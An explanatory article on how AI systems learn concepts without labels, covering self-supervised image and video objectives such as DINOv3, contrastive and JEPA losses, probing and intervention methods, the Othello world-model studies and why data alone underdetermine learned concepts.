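# Learning concepts without labels in AI systems

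## What it means to learn a concept without labels

An AI system learns a concept without labels when it picks up a reusable distinction, such as "animal" or "to the left of", from training examples that nobody labeled with it. Language models learn most of their distinctions by predicting the next piece of text, and many image models learn theirs by comparing or restoring parts of pictures. These methods have spread largely because labels cost money and unlabeled text and pictures are plentiful. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta image model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned from pictures alone and then served, with its parameters frozen, as the basis for object detection and image segmentation. Because nobody chose such a model's concepts from a list, anyone who wants to find one and use it to monitor or limit the model's behavior first has to establish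 what the model learned.

### The basic terms

Suppose a camera is fixed above a kitchen table where people set down cups and knives, one at a time. Each picture depends on which object is there, where it lies and what colour it is. These are latent variables, unobserved quantities that help produce the data. The camera records only pixels, and moving a cup by two centimetres changes thousands of pixel values even though only one latent variable, the cup's position, has changed.

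A neural network turns a picture's pixels into a shorter list of numbers, a vector, which is its representation of the picture. A concept is a distinction the system draws among its inputs and can reuse on new ones. If some pattern in the vector separates cups from knives, including cups that were not in the training data, the network has that concept. A label is an answer that a person or another outside source attaches to a training example, such as the word "knife" typed under a photograph.

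The concepts in a network need not match the latent variables that describe the table. A network might have a concept for "red cup on the left" and none for colour by itself. Some papers use "concept" for both the network's distinctions and the latent variables. In *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), a concept is a discrete latent variable whose values correspond to attributes that a person can interpret, such as tense or sentiment. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, also treat concepts as latent variables that generate the numbers inside a network. That usage suits their mathematics, but separate terms make it possible to describe a system whose distinctions do not match the variables behind the data.

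Researchers often train a linear probe to check whether a representation encodes colour. The probe multiplies each number in the vector *h* by a weight, adds the results and a constant, *w·h + b*, and classifies the picture as red if the total is positive. Researchers fit the weights on labelled pictures without changing the network. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum is enough to read off the colour, but not that the network uses colour for anything. The test also requires labels, even when the network was trained without them.

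Now suppose that every cup on the table is white and stands on the left, and every knife is grey and lies on the right. Sorting the pictures by shape, colour or position then gives the same two groups, so the pictures alone provide no reason to prefer one of the three. Whatever favours one of them is a selection preference: the network's architecture, a penalty on complicated solutions, the optimisation procedure, a decision to collect different pictures, or a person's judgement. Machine-learning researchers usually say "inductive bias", which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as all the assumptions a model incorporates.

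### Degrees of supervision

Training with and without labels are the ends of a scale.

| Degree | What people supply | With the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Full labels | An answer for every example | "Cup" or "knife" under each picture |
| A few labels | Answers for a small share of the examples | Fifty named pictures among 100,000 |
| Paired data | Which examples belong together, or what links them | Pictures of one cup before and after somebody moves it |
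| Self-supervision | A task whose correct answers come from the data | Predicting a hidden corner of the picture |
| Raw data | The recordings and a general method for finding structure | Grouping the pictures by similarity |

The boundary between learning with and without labels is loose. With a few labels, engineers can train a first model on the labelled data, use it to predict labels for the rest, and train a larger model on those predictions. Captions are harder to classify. CLIP and SigLIP, two widely used image models, learn by matching pictures with the text that accompanied them. Siméoni and colleagues class this as weak supervision, while Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, count both models as self-supervised alongside DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, which was trained without text. The disagreement matters because captions reflect people's choices about what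 to mention. Someone who writes "red cup" under a photograph picks out the colour and the object but may leave out the tablecloth.

### Human choices inside unlabelled data

Self-supervised training on raw data still depends on many human decisions. Someone points the camera, chooses when it records and discards the blurred frames. The training data for DINOv3 involved many such decisions. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which the platform's content moderation had already filtered. They grouped these by similarity and sampled evenly across the groups, which left 1,689 million. They added images that resembled those in chosen "seed" datasets, and then whole research collections, including ImageNet, whose makers had sorted its photographs into named categories. Training did not use the labels, but batches drawn only from ImageNet-1k, the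 smaller, standard version of ImageNet, made up 10% of training.

A comparison in the same report indicates how much these decisions matter. Siméoni and colleagues trained on the raw pool and on several selections from it, in shortened runs of 200,000 steps each. Compared with the raw pool, the final mixture raised the score on a species-recognition test from 70.1 to 87.0, and on a test of retrieving Paris landmarks from 63.3 to 85.9. Of the two methods used singly, retrieving images similar to the seed datasets gave the better ImageNet score (84.0 against 79.4, when the test classified each picture by its nearest neighbours), while even sampling did better on the landmarks (85.2 against 82.7). Some of the gain on ImageNet surely comes from training on pictures like those in the test, which is also a result of people's decisions about which pictures to include.

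Earlier choices also pass from one model to the next. The similarity groups for DINOv3 came from the representations of DINOv2. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) reports that the 142 million images curated for DINOv2 were selected from a pool of 1.2 billion by their closeness to seed images from ImageNet-22k (the larger version of ImageNet) and a landmark collection. ImageNet takes its categories from the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English, so those nouns indirectly influenced DINOv3 even though it had no labels.

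The training task involves further choices. Many methods take two altered copies of one picture, cropped, recoloured or mirrored, and train the network to give them similar representations. Whoever picks the alterations decides which differences the network should ignore. Mirroring a picture of a cup doesn't change what the object is, but it moves the cup from the left of the table to the right, so training a network to ignore mirroring pushes it to discard information about left-right position. Lao (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of road signs, where a flip can reverse the meaning.

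Lao generalises from such cases, arguing that a system trained without labels may still be supervised by people. They supervise it through the data, because photographers centre their subjects and collectors choose which pictures to keep. An image search for "cup", for example, returns many cups with the handle turned to the right. People also supervise through the objective, which builds in assumptions such as one dominant object per picture. The objective still applies this assumption to images where it is false, such as crowded scenes or microscope images. Lao also reviewed by hand 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and found that a growing share relied on a model somebody else had already trained, usually from one of a few families. When such a system seems to discover objects on its own, that ability may come from the older model's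 data. Lao proposes a short disclosure list that covers, among other things, the pre-trained models used, the rules for filtering the data and the alterations treated as harmless.

One could object that the distinction is empty because every learning system involves human choices. Lao accepts that they all do, but answers that unstated assumptions make it hard to tell why a method works or where it will fail. He also grants that some useful constraints come from geometry or motion and owe little to human taste. Some of his evidence is weak. The image search is only an illustration, and his chart showing that DINO models get worse when trained on more varied pictures tests them on ImageNet, whose pictures are of centred objects. "Supervision" is also a stretch for what a photographer does, since the photographer never supplied any answers. The DINOv3 comparison is better evidence that the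 choice of pictures acts as a selection preference than that it counts as supervision.

### Four questions about a reliable concept

People who call a learned concept reliable may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

- Recovery: does the concept track the latent variable that it is supposed to track?
- Stability: does the same concept come back when somebody repeats the training or the extraction?
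- Transfer: does it hold on kinds of input that training did not include?
- Specificity: does changing it inside the system change only what it should?

If cows and grass never appear without each other in the training pictures, a cow detector that responds to grass gets every picture right. Testing it on more such pictures won't expose the error, so a good score doesn't show whether the detector has learned to recognize cows. Models can also get useful information from backgrounds in more varied pictures. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), models trained only on backgrounds reached around 40–50% accuracy on ordinary photographs, where guessing gives 11%.

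The detector breaks down when it is applied to new settings. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) submitted photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service. It returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for a cow in an Alpine pasture, but for a cow on a beach the top five labels included water and seashore and no animal. Their measurements on wildlife camera images are stronger evidence than these few photographs. A classifier's error rose from 19% at the camera sites used in training to 41% at new sites. Cropping the images to the animal cut these figures to 8% and 20%, but error still more than doubled at new sites, so background is evidently only part of the problem.

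Those systems learned from labels, but label-free models show something similar, so the grass problem may not come only from the label "cow" rewarding any cue that predicts it. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) compared DINO, the first model of that family, with DINOv2. It found a DINO concept that seems to react to siamangs (a kind of gibbon) on grass, while DINOv2 grouped siamangs across varied surroundings. This evidence is only suggestive because it rests on people inspecting groups of pictures. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect more broadly by comparing how models score on photographs of an object beside things it usually appears with and beside things it doesn't. Models from five families, including self-supervised ones, scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower on the unusual combinations. More pre-training data did not narrow the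 gap, and larger models narrowed it but did not close it.

A self-supervised model does not name categories, so such a test also needs labelled examples, and some of the gap may arise at that step. Unusual photographs may also be harder for reasons other than the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) warns against attributing CLIP's drop in performance on animals in unexpected settings to the background alone.

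The grass detector could be very stable. If grass is the easiest cue in the pictures, every training run may produce the same detector, and agreement between runs would then only show that the mistake is repeatable. Instability is a separate problem. Squires and Ravikumar point to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce very different dictionaries.

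Specificity matters when someone steers a model, that is, changes its behaviour by editing its representation while it runs. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this on image models by erasing a concept. They took a direction *v* of length one that stands for the concept and subtracted the representation's component along it, giving *h − (v·h)v*. Then they measured accuracy on pictures that already lacked the concept, where erasing it should change nothing. In one test, they used DINOv2 representations of celebrity faces, with concepts such as "smiling", and the task was to classify the person's sex. Two ways of finding *v* detected the concepts equally well, but erasing along their directions affected accuracy very differently. With both, a random picture with the concept outscored a random picture without it 83% of the time. The first method subtracts the average representation of pictures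 without the concept from the average of those with it, and it shifted accuracy by 15.3 points on average. The second weights each number in the representation by how well that number alone separates the two groups, and it shifted accuracy by 0.6 points. Similarly, an engineer who used the cow detector to erase "cow" would in fact erase grass, and might disturb how the system handles sheep, football pitches and lawns.

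### The central question

If several sets of concepts meet the training criterion equally well on the same data, and they differ in more than trivial ways such as the order of the concepts, then something other than the data and the criterion must determine which set the system learns.

Two models can fit the same data equally well and still disagree about what a reading means, as an example adapted from Squires and Ravikumar shows. Suppose a crude sensor reports only whether an object is "bright" or "dull", and each reading occurs half the time. In one model, half the objects are knives, which are always bright, and half are cups, which are always dull. In the other, a quarter are knives, which are always bright, and three quarters are cups, a third of which are glazed and therefore bright. The second model also gives bright readings half the time (¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½), so no amount of data from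 the sensor can distinguish the two. Yet a bright object is certainly a knife in the first model and equally likely to be a knife or a cup in the second.

When several concepts fit the training data, something always determines which one a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in pictures where shape, size and location all gave the right answer. People sort such pictures by shape. The network used location, which became clear only when it was tested on pictures with the objects moved. Geirhos and colleagues say a convolutional network could not have used location because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, so changing the architecture alone would have ruled out the concept this network learned. Changing the data can also affect which concept a network learns. Gairola and colleagues pasted objects into training pictures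 next to objects they rarely appear with. This cut the gap between results on usual and unusual combinations by up to 23 points on synthetic scenes, but by no more than 1.6 points on real photographs.

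## How prediction, comparison and reconstruction produce concepts

Training without labels still requires a loss, a number that the training program computes from the network's output on a batch of examples. The optimiser adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce that number. None of the losses in this section is defined in terms of cups or knives, but a network can still acquire the concept "cup", because separating cups from knives may help it match two crops of one photograph or fill in a missing corner. The choice of loss is therefore also a selection preference, since it determines which distinctions are useful in training.

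### Comparing examples

Contrastive learning begins with two altered copies, or views, of the same picture, such as two different crops. The network encodes both, along with views of other pictures, and training makes the matching pair more similar than the mismatched ones. The usual loss is InfoNCE:

loss = −ln [ exp(*s₊*/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*τ*) ]

Here *s₊* is the similarity between a picture and its matching view, the sum runs over all the candidates including the match, and *τ* is a temperature that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. This is the ordinary loss for a classifier that picks the matching view from the candidates.

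A network compares a picture of a white cup with three candidates: another crop of the same picture (similarity 0.9), a picture of a different cup (0.1) and a picture of a knife (0.0). Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.5 gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0, whose exponentials are about 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00. The matching crop's share of the total is 6.05/8.27, or 73%, so the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the network gave every picture the same vector, all three similarities would be equal, the match's share would be one third, and the loss would be ln 3, about 1.10.

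In the same example, training pushes each wrong candidate away with a strength equal to its share divided by the temperature, which is about 0.30 for the other cup and 0.24 for the knife. Training therefore pushes the two cups apart slightly harder than it pushes the cup away from the knife. The loss alone doesn't group objects by category, but cups still tend to end up near each other, presumably because networks map similar inputs to similar vectors and a tight crop of one cup looks much like a tight crop of another.

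InfoNCE rewards a model for encoding whatever the two views share and the other pictures in the batch lack. Recolouring the views differently therefore removes the reward for encoding colour, and mirroring does the same for left-right position. If every picture in the batch has a different tablecloth, the model can match two views of a cup by the tablecloth alone, without encoding the cup.

Contrastive learning is often explained as maximising the mutual information between the two views, or how much one view's vector reveals about the other's. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, point out that mutual information stays the same under any reversible scrambling of the vectors, so it can't explain why the representations are useful. They describe contrastive learning and several of its rivals as a sum of two terms. One is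 high when the vectors of related examples fit an assumed pattern, such as lying close together on a sphere. The other is the entropy of the vectors, which is high when they spread out. In their experiments, adding a mutual-information term made no systematic difference to how well a linear probe could classify pictures. But changing only the entropy estimator raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, from 65.3% to 69.5%, with a reported uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

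### Agreement without wrong candidates

Other methods drop the wrong candidates and only train the vectors of two views to agree. A network can then reach a perfect score by giving every input the same vector, a failure called collapse. Many of the techniques in self-supervised learning exist to prevent it. InfoNCE penalises collapse directly, with a loss of 1.10 in the example.

VICReg, a method from 2021, prevents collapse by adding loss terms that keep each number in the vector varying across the batch and keep different numbers from duplicating each other. Mikulasch and Zenke show that these terms approximately maximise the logarithm of the determinant of the vectors' covariance matrix, which measures the volume the vectors fill. For a vector of two numbers, each with variance 1 and with correlation *ρ*, this logarithm is ln(1 − *ρ*²). It is 0 when the numbers are uncorrelated and −1.66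 at a correlation of 0.9, and it falls without limit as the correlation approaches 1. The terms therefore also discourage partial collapse, where the vectors vary but only along a few directions.

BYOL (2020) takes another route, called self-distillation. It uses two copies of the network. The student encodes one view and passes the result through a small predictor *p*, and the teacher encodes the other view. The loss is the squared distance between the two:

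loss = ‖*p*(*z*) − sg(*z′*)‖²

The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, so the optimiser treats the teacher's vector as fixed and updates only the student. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, *θ*(teacher) ← *λθ*(teacher) + (1 − *λ*)*θ*(student), with *λ* close to 1.

A constant output would still bring this loss to zero, so the formula does not rule out collapse, but training usually avoids it. Researchers disagree about how well the reason is understood. Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) say in *LeVJEPA* that no analytical guarantee against collapse is available for such mechanisms. Mikulasch and Zenke derive the stop-gradient loss as what they call a heuristic approximation to maximising the vectors' entropy, which would explain why the vectors spread out.

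The DINO models use a student and a teacher too, but compare probabilities instead of vectors. Each network scores a view against a large set of learned prototypes and turns the scores into probabilities *pₖ*, and the student learns to match the teacher:

loss = −Σₖ *pₖ*(teacher) ln *pₖ*(student)

The model could collapse by choosing the same prototype for every picture or by making all prototypes equally likely for every picture. Centring counteracts the first by subtracting each prototype's running average from the teacher's scores, which removes the advantage of a prototype that always scores high. Centring alone could lead to the second, so the teacher also uses a lower temperature than the student, which sharpens its choice. With scores of 0.2 and 0 for two prototypes, a temperature of 0.1 gives the leading one a probability of 88%, and a temperature of 0.05 gives it 98%. A prototype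 can come to represent something like "dog's head", although nobody defined it, because different crops of dogs are repeatedly assigned to it.

DINOv3 combines several of these devices. Its initial loss is the sum of the DINO term for whole pictures, a similar term called iBOT for patches hidden from the student, and a small term that spreads the vectors within a batch. It also replaces centring with a procedure that evens out how often a batch uses each prototype. Despite these measures, Siméoni and colleagues found that in long training runs segmentation, the task of assigning each part of a picture to a category, got worse after about 200,000 steps, even as accuracy on ImageNet kept rising. In the largest model, segmentation performance fell below its early level. The vectors of individual patches had become more like the vector for the whole picture and more like those of unrelated patches.

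Their remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the model with an earlier snapshot of itself that still had good patch vectors. If the rows of *X* are the patch vectors of one picture, scaled to length one, then *XXᵀ* lists the similarity of every patch to every other. The added loss is

‖*X*(student)*X*(student)ᵀ − *X*(snapshot)*X*(snapshot)ᵀ‖²

This preserves the pattern of similarities but lets the vectors themselves change. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps, even when the repair began after a million steps of ordinary training. *Human-JEPA* (2026) reports a related problem in a video model that its developers continued to train on footage of people. The teacher drifted, and the detailed patch-level information collapsed without any obvious sign. Tying the targets to the frozen starting model prevented this. Neither failure would have been visible from the loss or a single overall accuracy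 score.

### Predicting a representation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, hides part of the input and predicts the representation of the missing part. *E* encodes the visible part, a predictor *P* guesses the vectors for the hidden part, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder, *Ē*, supplies the targets from the full input. For Meta's V-JEPA video models, *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025) describes the loss as the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and target vectors:

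loss = ‖*P*(*E*(visible)) − sg(*Ē*(full))‖₁

In a clip of a hand reaching for a cup, a network can use the visible frames to predict that the hidden ones show fingers around the handle, but it can't predict the exact glint on the glaze. Because the network also produces the targets, it can lower its error by leaving the glint out of them. The objective thus favors keeping what is predictable from context and dropping the rest. This is useful when the rest is noise, but the network may also drop unpredictable details that matter, such as a small warning light that flashes at random.

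Because the network can simplify its targets, it can also collapse. The V-JEPA models guard against this with the slow teacher and the stop-gradient, as BYOL does. LeVJEPA, a video model from Kuhn and colleagues, removes both. It comes from the same family but has no separate predictor. It brings the vectors of several cropped and recoloured views of a clip close to the vector of the full view, and adds a penalty called SIGReg on the overall distribution of vectors. At each step, SIGReg projects the batch of vectors onto randomly chosen directions and measures how far each list of numbers departs from a standard bell curve. If the projection onto every direction is a standard bell curve, the vectors together form a round Gaussian cloud. A constant output puts all the numbers at a single point, far from a bell curve, so the penalty excludes collapse by design. Whether the network also recovers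 the latent variables behind the data depends on further assumptions.

Kuhn and colleagues trained LeVJEPA and V-JEPA 2, the 2025 model in the V-JEPA line, on the same data for the same number of passes. LeVJEPA matched or beat V-JEPA 2 at three model sizes with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. Much of the saving came from randomly discarding 95% of the patches in every view, which also raised ImageNet accuracy from 33.9% to 47.6%. Discarding patches probably acts as one more alteration, since the network has to produce a similar vector from the remaining patches. These results are small-scale. The researchers also drew the training clips from a collection of labelled action videos and balanced the sample by category, so labels influenced the data even though the loss did not use them.

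### Reconstructing or generating the data

If the target is the data itself, the network can't make its task easier by changing the target. A masked autoencoder hides patches of a picture and learns to fill in their pixels by minimizing the average squared error over them. A network that gave every picture the same vector would fill every gap with the same average patch and have a large error, so the method needs no special protection against collapse. Its drawback is that every hidden pixel counts equally. Getting the grain of a wooden table right may reduce the error more than getting a cup on it right, because the table covers more of the picture.

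Reconstruction can also be too easy. In video, a network can often fill in a hidden patch by copying the same place in the next frame, without representing what is there. VideoMAE therefore hides the same region in every frame, and Kuhn and colleagues note that this allows it to hide 90–95% of the clip.

Language models apply the same idea to text. Some predict masked words from both sides, but most now predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from those before it:

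loss = −Σₜ ln *p*(*xₜ* | *x₁*, …, *xₜ₋₁*)

In the text "The cup is to the left of the knife, so the knife is to the … of the cup", a model that gives "right" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at the gap, and one that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 0.05. By reducing the loss, a model can learn any distinction that improves its predictions somewhere in the training text, including who is speaking, which language the text is in and whether a claim is a joke. Keeping track of differences that never affect later text doesn't reduce the loss. The loss also doesn't determine how the model arrives at its prediction. In this example, a rule that replaces "left" with "right" works as well as a concept of spatial relations, and only more varied sentences could distinguish the two.

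A variational autoencoder (VAE) squeezes each picture through a small set of latent numbers *z* and reconstructs it from them. The encoder outputs a bell curve for each number, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the loss has two parts:

loss = −E[ln *p*(*x*|*z*)] + KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first part measures how poorly the decoder reconstructs the picture. The second penalises information by measuring how far the encoder's curve departs from a standard one. For each latent number, the penalty is ½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²). A number that carries no information about the picture has *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1, so its penalty is zero. One that encodes a cup's position precisely, say with *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 0.1, has a penalty of about 3.8. Training favours encoding the position only if that improves the reconstruction term by more than 3.8. Variables that affect many pixels therefore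 tend to be encoded first and small details tend to be lost, which is why VAE pictures often look blurred. These models also have their own form of collapse. If the decoder is powerful enough to do well without *z*, the encoder can minimise the penalty by sending no information. Engineers counter this by weakening the decoder or phasing in the penalty gradually.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. The training program mixes a picture *x* with random noise *ε*, giving √*a*·*x* + √(1 − *a*)·*ε*, and the network estimates which noise went in:

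loss = ‖*ε* − *ε̂*(noisy picture, noise level)‖²

When *a* is near 1, most of the picture is visible and the task is mainly about fine texture. When *a* is near 0, only traces of the overall layout survive, and a good estimate depends on what pictures generally look like. Coarse and fine distinctions therefore both help the same network make its estimates. Training discourages collapse because a constant output would not predict the noise. A diffusion model has no single vector designated as its representation, so researchers look for concepts in its intermediate layers.

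Mikulasch and Zenke doubt that comparison discards detail that reconstruction would keep. Self-supervised models typically represent an image with hundreds or thousands of numbers, while estimates suggest that natural images vary along only a few tens of dimensions, so there is room to keep nearly everything. They argue that the objective mainly rearranges information, making abstract properties easy to read off and pixel details harder to recover. If they are right, "the model discards colour" often means only that a simple probe can't find the colour information, and a better probe might.

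### Concepts in vision and video models

A linear probe is the standard test of what such training has produced. When Siméoni and colleagues trained one on DINOv3, it reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 89.1% of SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned pictures. On ADE20k, a segmentation test with 150 categories, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 55.9% for DINOv3 and 42.7% for SigLIP 2. A plausible reason is that captions describe whole pictures and rarely describe the boundaries between the things in them.

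Another of their tests trained no classifier. An algorithm split each picture in two using only the similarities between patch vectors, and the researchers checked whether the resulting region matched an object. On the VOC 2007 photographs, it matched in 66.1% of pictures with DINOv3, 55.6% with DINOv2 and 61.1% with a small version of the original DINO. The researchers tuned a similarity threshold for each model, but the grouping into objects was already largely present in the vectors. DINOv2 scored lower than the original DINO, so a newer model with better overall accuracy can be worse at this grouping.

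In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared frozen models on segmentation and depth estimation. In the depth test, a single linear layer estimates how far away each part of an indoor scene is. LingBot-Vision is their own model.

| Model | Training data | Parameters | Segmentation score, ADE20k (higher is better) | Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) |
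|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Captioned pictures | 1 billion | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 1 billion | 49.5 | 0.372 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures | 7 billion | 55.9 | 0.309 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mainly video | 1 billion | 24.4 | 0.642 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Video and pictures | 1 billion | 47.8 | 0.350 |
| LingBot-Vision | Pictures | 1 billion | 53.5 | 0.296 |

These models learned without distance labels, yet a weighted sum of their vectors gives a usable estimate of distance. The most striking improvement is from V-JEPA 2 to V-JEPA 2.1. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley et al., 2026) changed the loss so that visible patches contribute to it as well as hidden ones, and applied it at several layers of the network. Under the older loss, the vector for a visible patch only had to help predict other patches, so it did not have to represent what was at its own location. The paper also changed the data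 and the scale, so the new loss may not explain all of the improvement.

V-JEPA 2 did better than DINOv3 on a benchmark that depends on motion and worse on one that depends mostly on appearance. On Something-Something v2, which tests recognition of actions that depend on motion, Siméoni and colleagues measured 73.8% for V-JEPA 2 and 70.1% for DINOv3, each with one clip per video. On Kinetics-400, where the objects and scenery are usually enough to identify the action, DINOv3 led by 87.8% to 83.3%. Kuhn and colleagues found the same division in a more controlled comparison. They trained a DINOv2 model on single frames from the videos they used for LeVJEPA, with equal computation. LeVJEPA came close to it on appearance and nearly doubled its accuracy on motion. All of LeVJEPA's views cover the same 16 frames, so its loss never rewards ignoring movement, whereas single frames contain no movement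 for a model to encode.

Comparisons between finished models rarely isolate the effect of the training objective. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) reports linear-probe accuracies of 50.6% for a masked autoencoder, 72.9% for iBOT and 81.1% for DINOv2, all using networks of the same size. The ranking is consistent with the idea that pixel reconstruction makes categories harder to read from a model's representations, but DINOv2 also trained on far more images. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) compares encoders of one size on outdoor scenes and attributes a spread of 4.7 points to pretraining alone. That attribution is fair, but pretraining includes the data as well as the objective. One of the objectives compared matches images with text, so it requires captioned images, which the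 others don't.

An experiment by Fu and colleagues better separates the effect of harder gaps from the effect of what the network has to predict in them. They trained networks on ImageNet pictures under one configuration and varied the task. The baseline used the DINO and iBOT losses and got 81.4% of pixels approximately right on the depth test. Hiding the patches that contain object boundaries made the gaps harder, but with the same losses it didn't improve the score, which was 81.2%. Making the network also predict the geometry of those boundaries, which the teacher estimated without labels, added about 3 points.

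Nobody knows all the latent variables behind a photograph. Mikulasch and Zenke worked with artificial videos of a moving dot, in which the dot's true position is known at every moment. Their model learned only by predicting its own next representation, and a linear readout then recovered the dot's position almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.99, where 1 is perfect). They also trained a model on recordings from the hippocampus of rats running back and forth along a track. This model's internal states formed a circle, ordered by the rat's position and direction of travel, although the training data contained only nerve impulses.

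Results on familiar photographs don't always carry over to other kinds of images. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) tested frozen networks on segmenting images of rubber rings. A network trained on ImageNet labels scored 73.25, and one trained to imitate DINOv3 scored 72.32. When the researchers then trained the whole network on the new images, the DINOv3 version improved clearly and the label-trained one didn't. The frozen test alone would have suggested that DINOv3 offered no advantage on such images.

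### Board states and the order of learning

Whether sequence models learn concepts is a harder question, because their training data may never show the thing that a concept is about. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to predict the next move in millions of games of the board game Othello, written as sequences such as "D3, C5". The model was never given a board or the rules, but its top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal vectors. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when they used vectors from an untrained copy of the same network.

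Linear probes did much worse, with errors above 20%, which suggested that the model stored the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure to the labels, which in the first study recorded whether a square was black or white. Linear probes worked very well when the labels instead recorded whether the square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This encoding makes sense for a model that predicts moves, since it can then use the same rule for both players. The original labels described the board accurately, but linear probes trained on them missed a concept that the model represented linearly.

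In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied when concepts appear in diffusion models by training small models on artificial pictures of shapes that varied in colour and size. The models first learned whichever property changed the pictures more. Making the colours more distinct led the models to learn colour earlier, and widening the gap in size had the same effect for size. By intervening on the models' inputs and internal activity, the researchers also showed that the models could produce an unseen combination, such as a small blue shape, before ordinary prompts brought it out. Because the models received the colour and size of each picture as an input, the experiment is better evidence about the order in which concepts form than about learning without labels.

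### What a successful probe shows

A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. A powerful enough classifier could detect a cup from the pixels of a photograph, but this would not show that the camera has the concept "cup". A more powerful probe may also be computing more of the answer itself.

The choice of probe has a large effect on the result. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, a linear probe on a mid-sized DINOv3 model reaches 76.8%, and a probe that learns which patches to attend to reaches 83.4% on the same frozen network. Kuhn and colleagues use the second type for ImageNet because their objective doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can separate the categories. This type of probe is a sensible way to measure how much information a representation contains, but its success is weaker evidence that the model itself separates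 the categories. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, as the Othello and rubber-ring results show.

One reply to the objection is to measure how much the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorising the labels. They called a probe selective if it did well on the real task, such as identifying parts of speech, and badly on the arbitrary one. Several popular probes with hidden layers were not selective, while simpler linear probes were far more selective and almost as accurate on the real task. Another control is to probe an untrained network. Probes on the untrained Othello model had an error of 26.2% using only what they could get from the list of moves, so most of the improvement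 to 1.7% must come from training the model.

Controls make it less likely that the concept came from the probe rather than the model, but they don't show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the representation and observe how the model's output changes. Li and colleagues altered the Othello model's internal vectors until their probe classified one square as the opposite colour, then let the model continue. If the model used the encoded board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. Before the change, its predictions differed from those moves by about 2.7 squares on average, and afterwards by about 0.1. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, so recall of training games alone can't explain the result. Nanda and colleagues got a similar effect by adding a single direction for "mine" or "yours" to the vector.

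Interventions also have weaknesses. An edit can push the network into a state that no real input would cause, and its behavior there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. If erasing a concept changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. An edit may also disturb more than its target, as happened in the celebrity-face test. The Othello result is persuasive because the rules of the game specify exactly which moves should change and which should stay the same, but few concepts in a general language model have such exact rules.

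A frozen image model such as DINOv3 outputs vectors and makes no decisions, so a probe can show only which concepts are available in those vectors. The question of whether a concept is used barely arises until someone builds a system on top of the model. A robot or content filter that reads the vectors may rely on the direction for "cup", the direction for "tablecloth", or both, and its engineers would have to run interventions on the complete system to find out.

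## Why data alone do not settle which concepts are learned

Contrastive learning, reconstruction and next-word prediction all come with selection preferences, such as the alterations a method treats as harmless or the separate bell curve a VAE gives each latent number. One way to see how much these preferences contribute is to imagine a learner without any. According to an argument that philosophers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have made in different forms, such a learner would end up with no particular concepts at all. It has three premises:

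1. The learner accepts any set of concepts that meets its criterion on the data.
2. Many different sets meet the criterion equally well.
3. The learner has no other ground for ranking them.

If all three premises hold, the data and the criterion don't determine which concepts the learner acquires. Premises 1 and 3 only state what having no selection preference means. Premise 2 needs proof, and proofs exist for similarity between objects, rules learned from examples, and latent variables.

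### Similarity between objects

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that any two distinct objects are equally similar if similarity is measured by counting which of all possible properties they share. He named the theorem after the ugly duckling because, by this measure, the duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Grouping similar objects is an obvious way to form concepts without labels, but this measure gives no basis for grouping some objects together rather than others.

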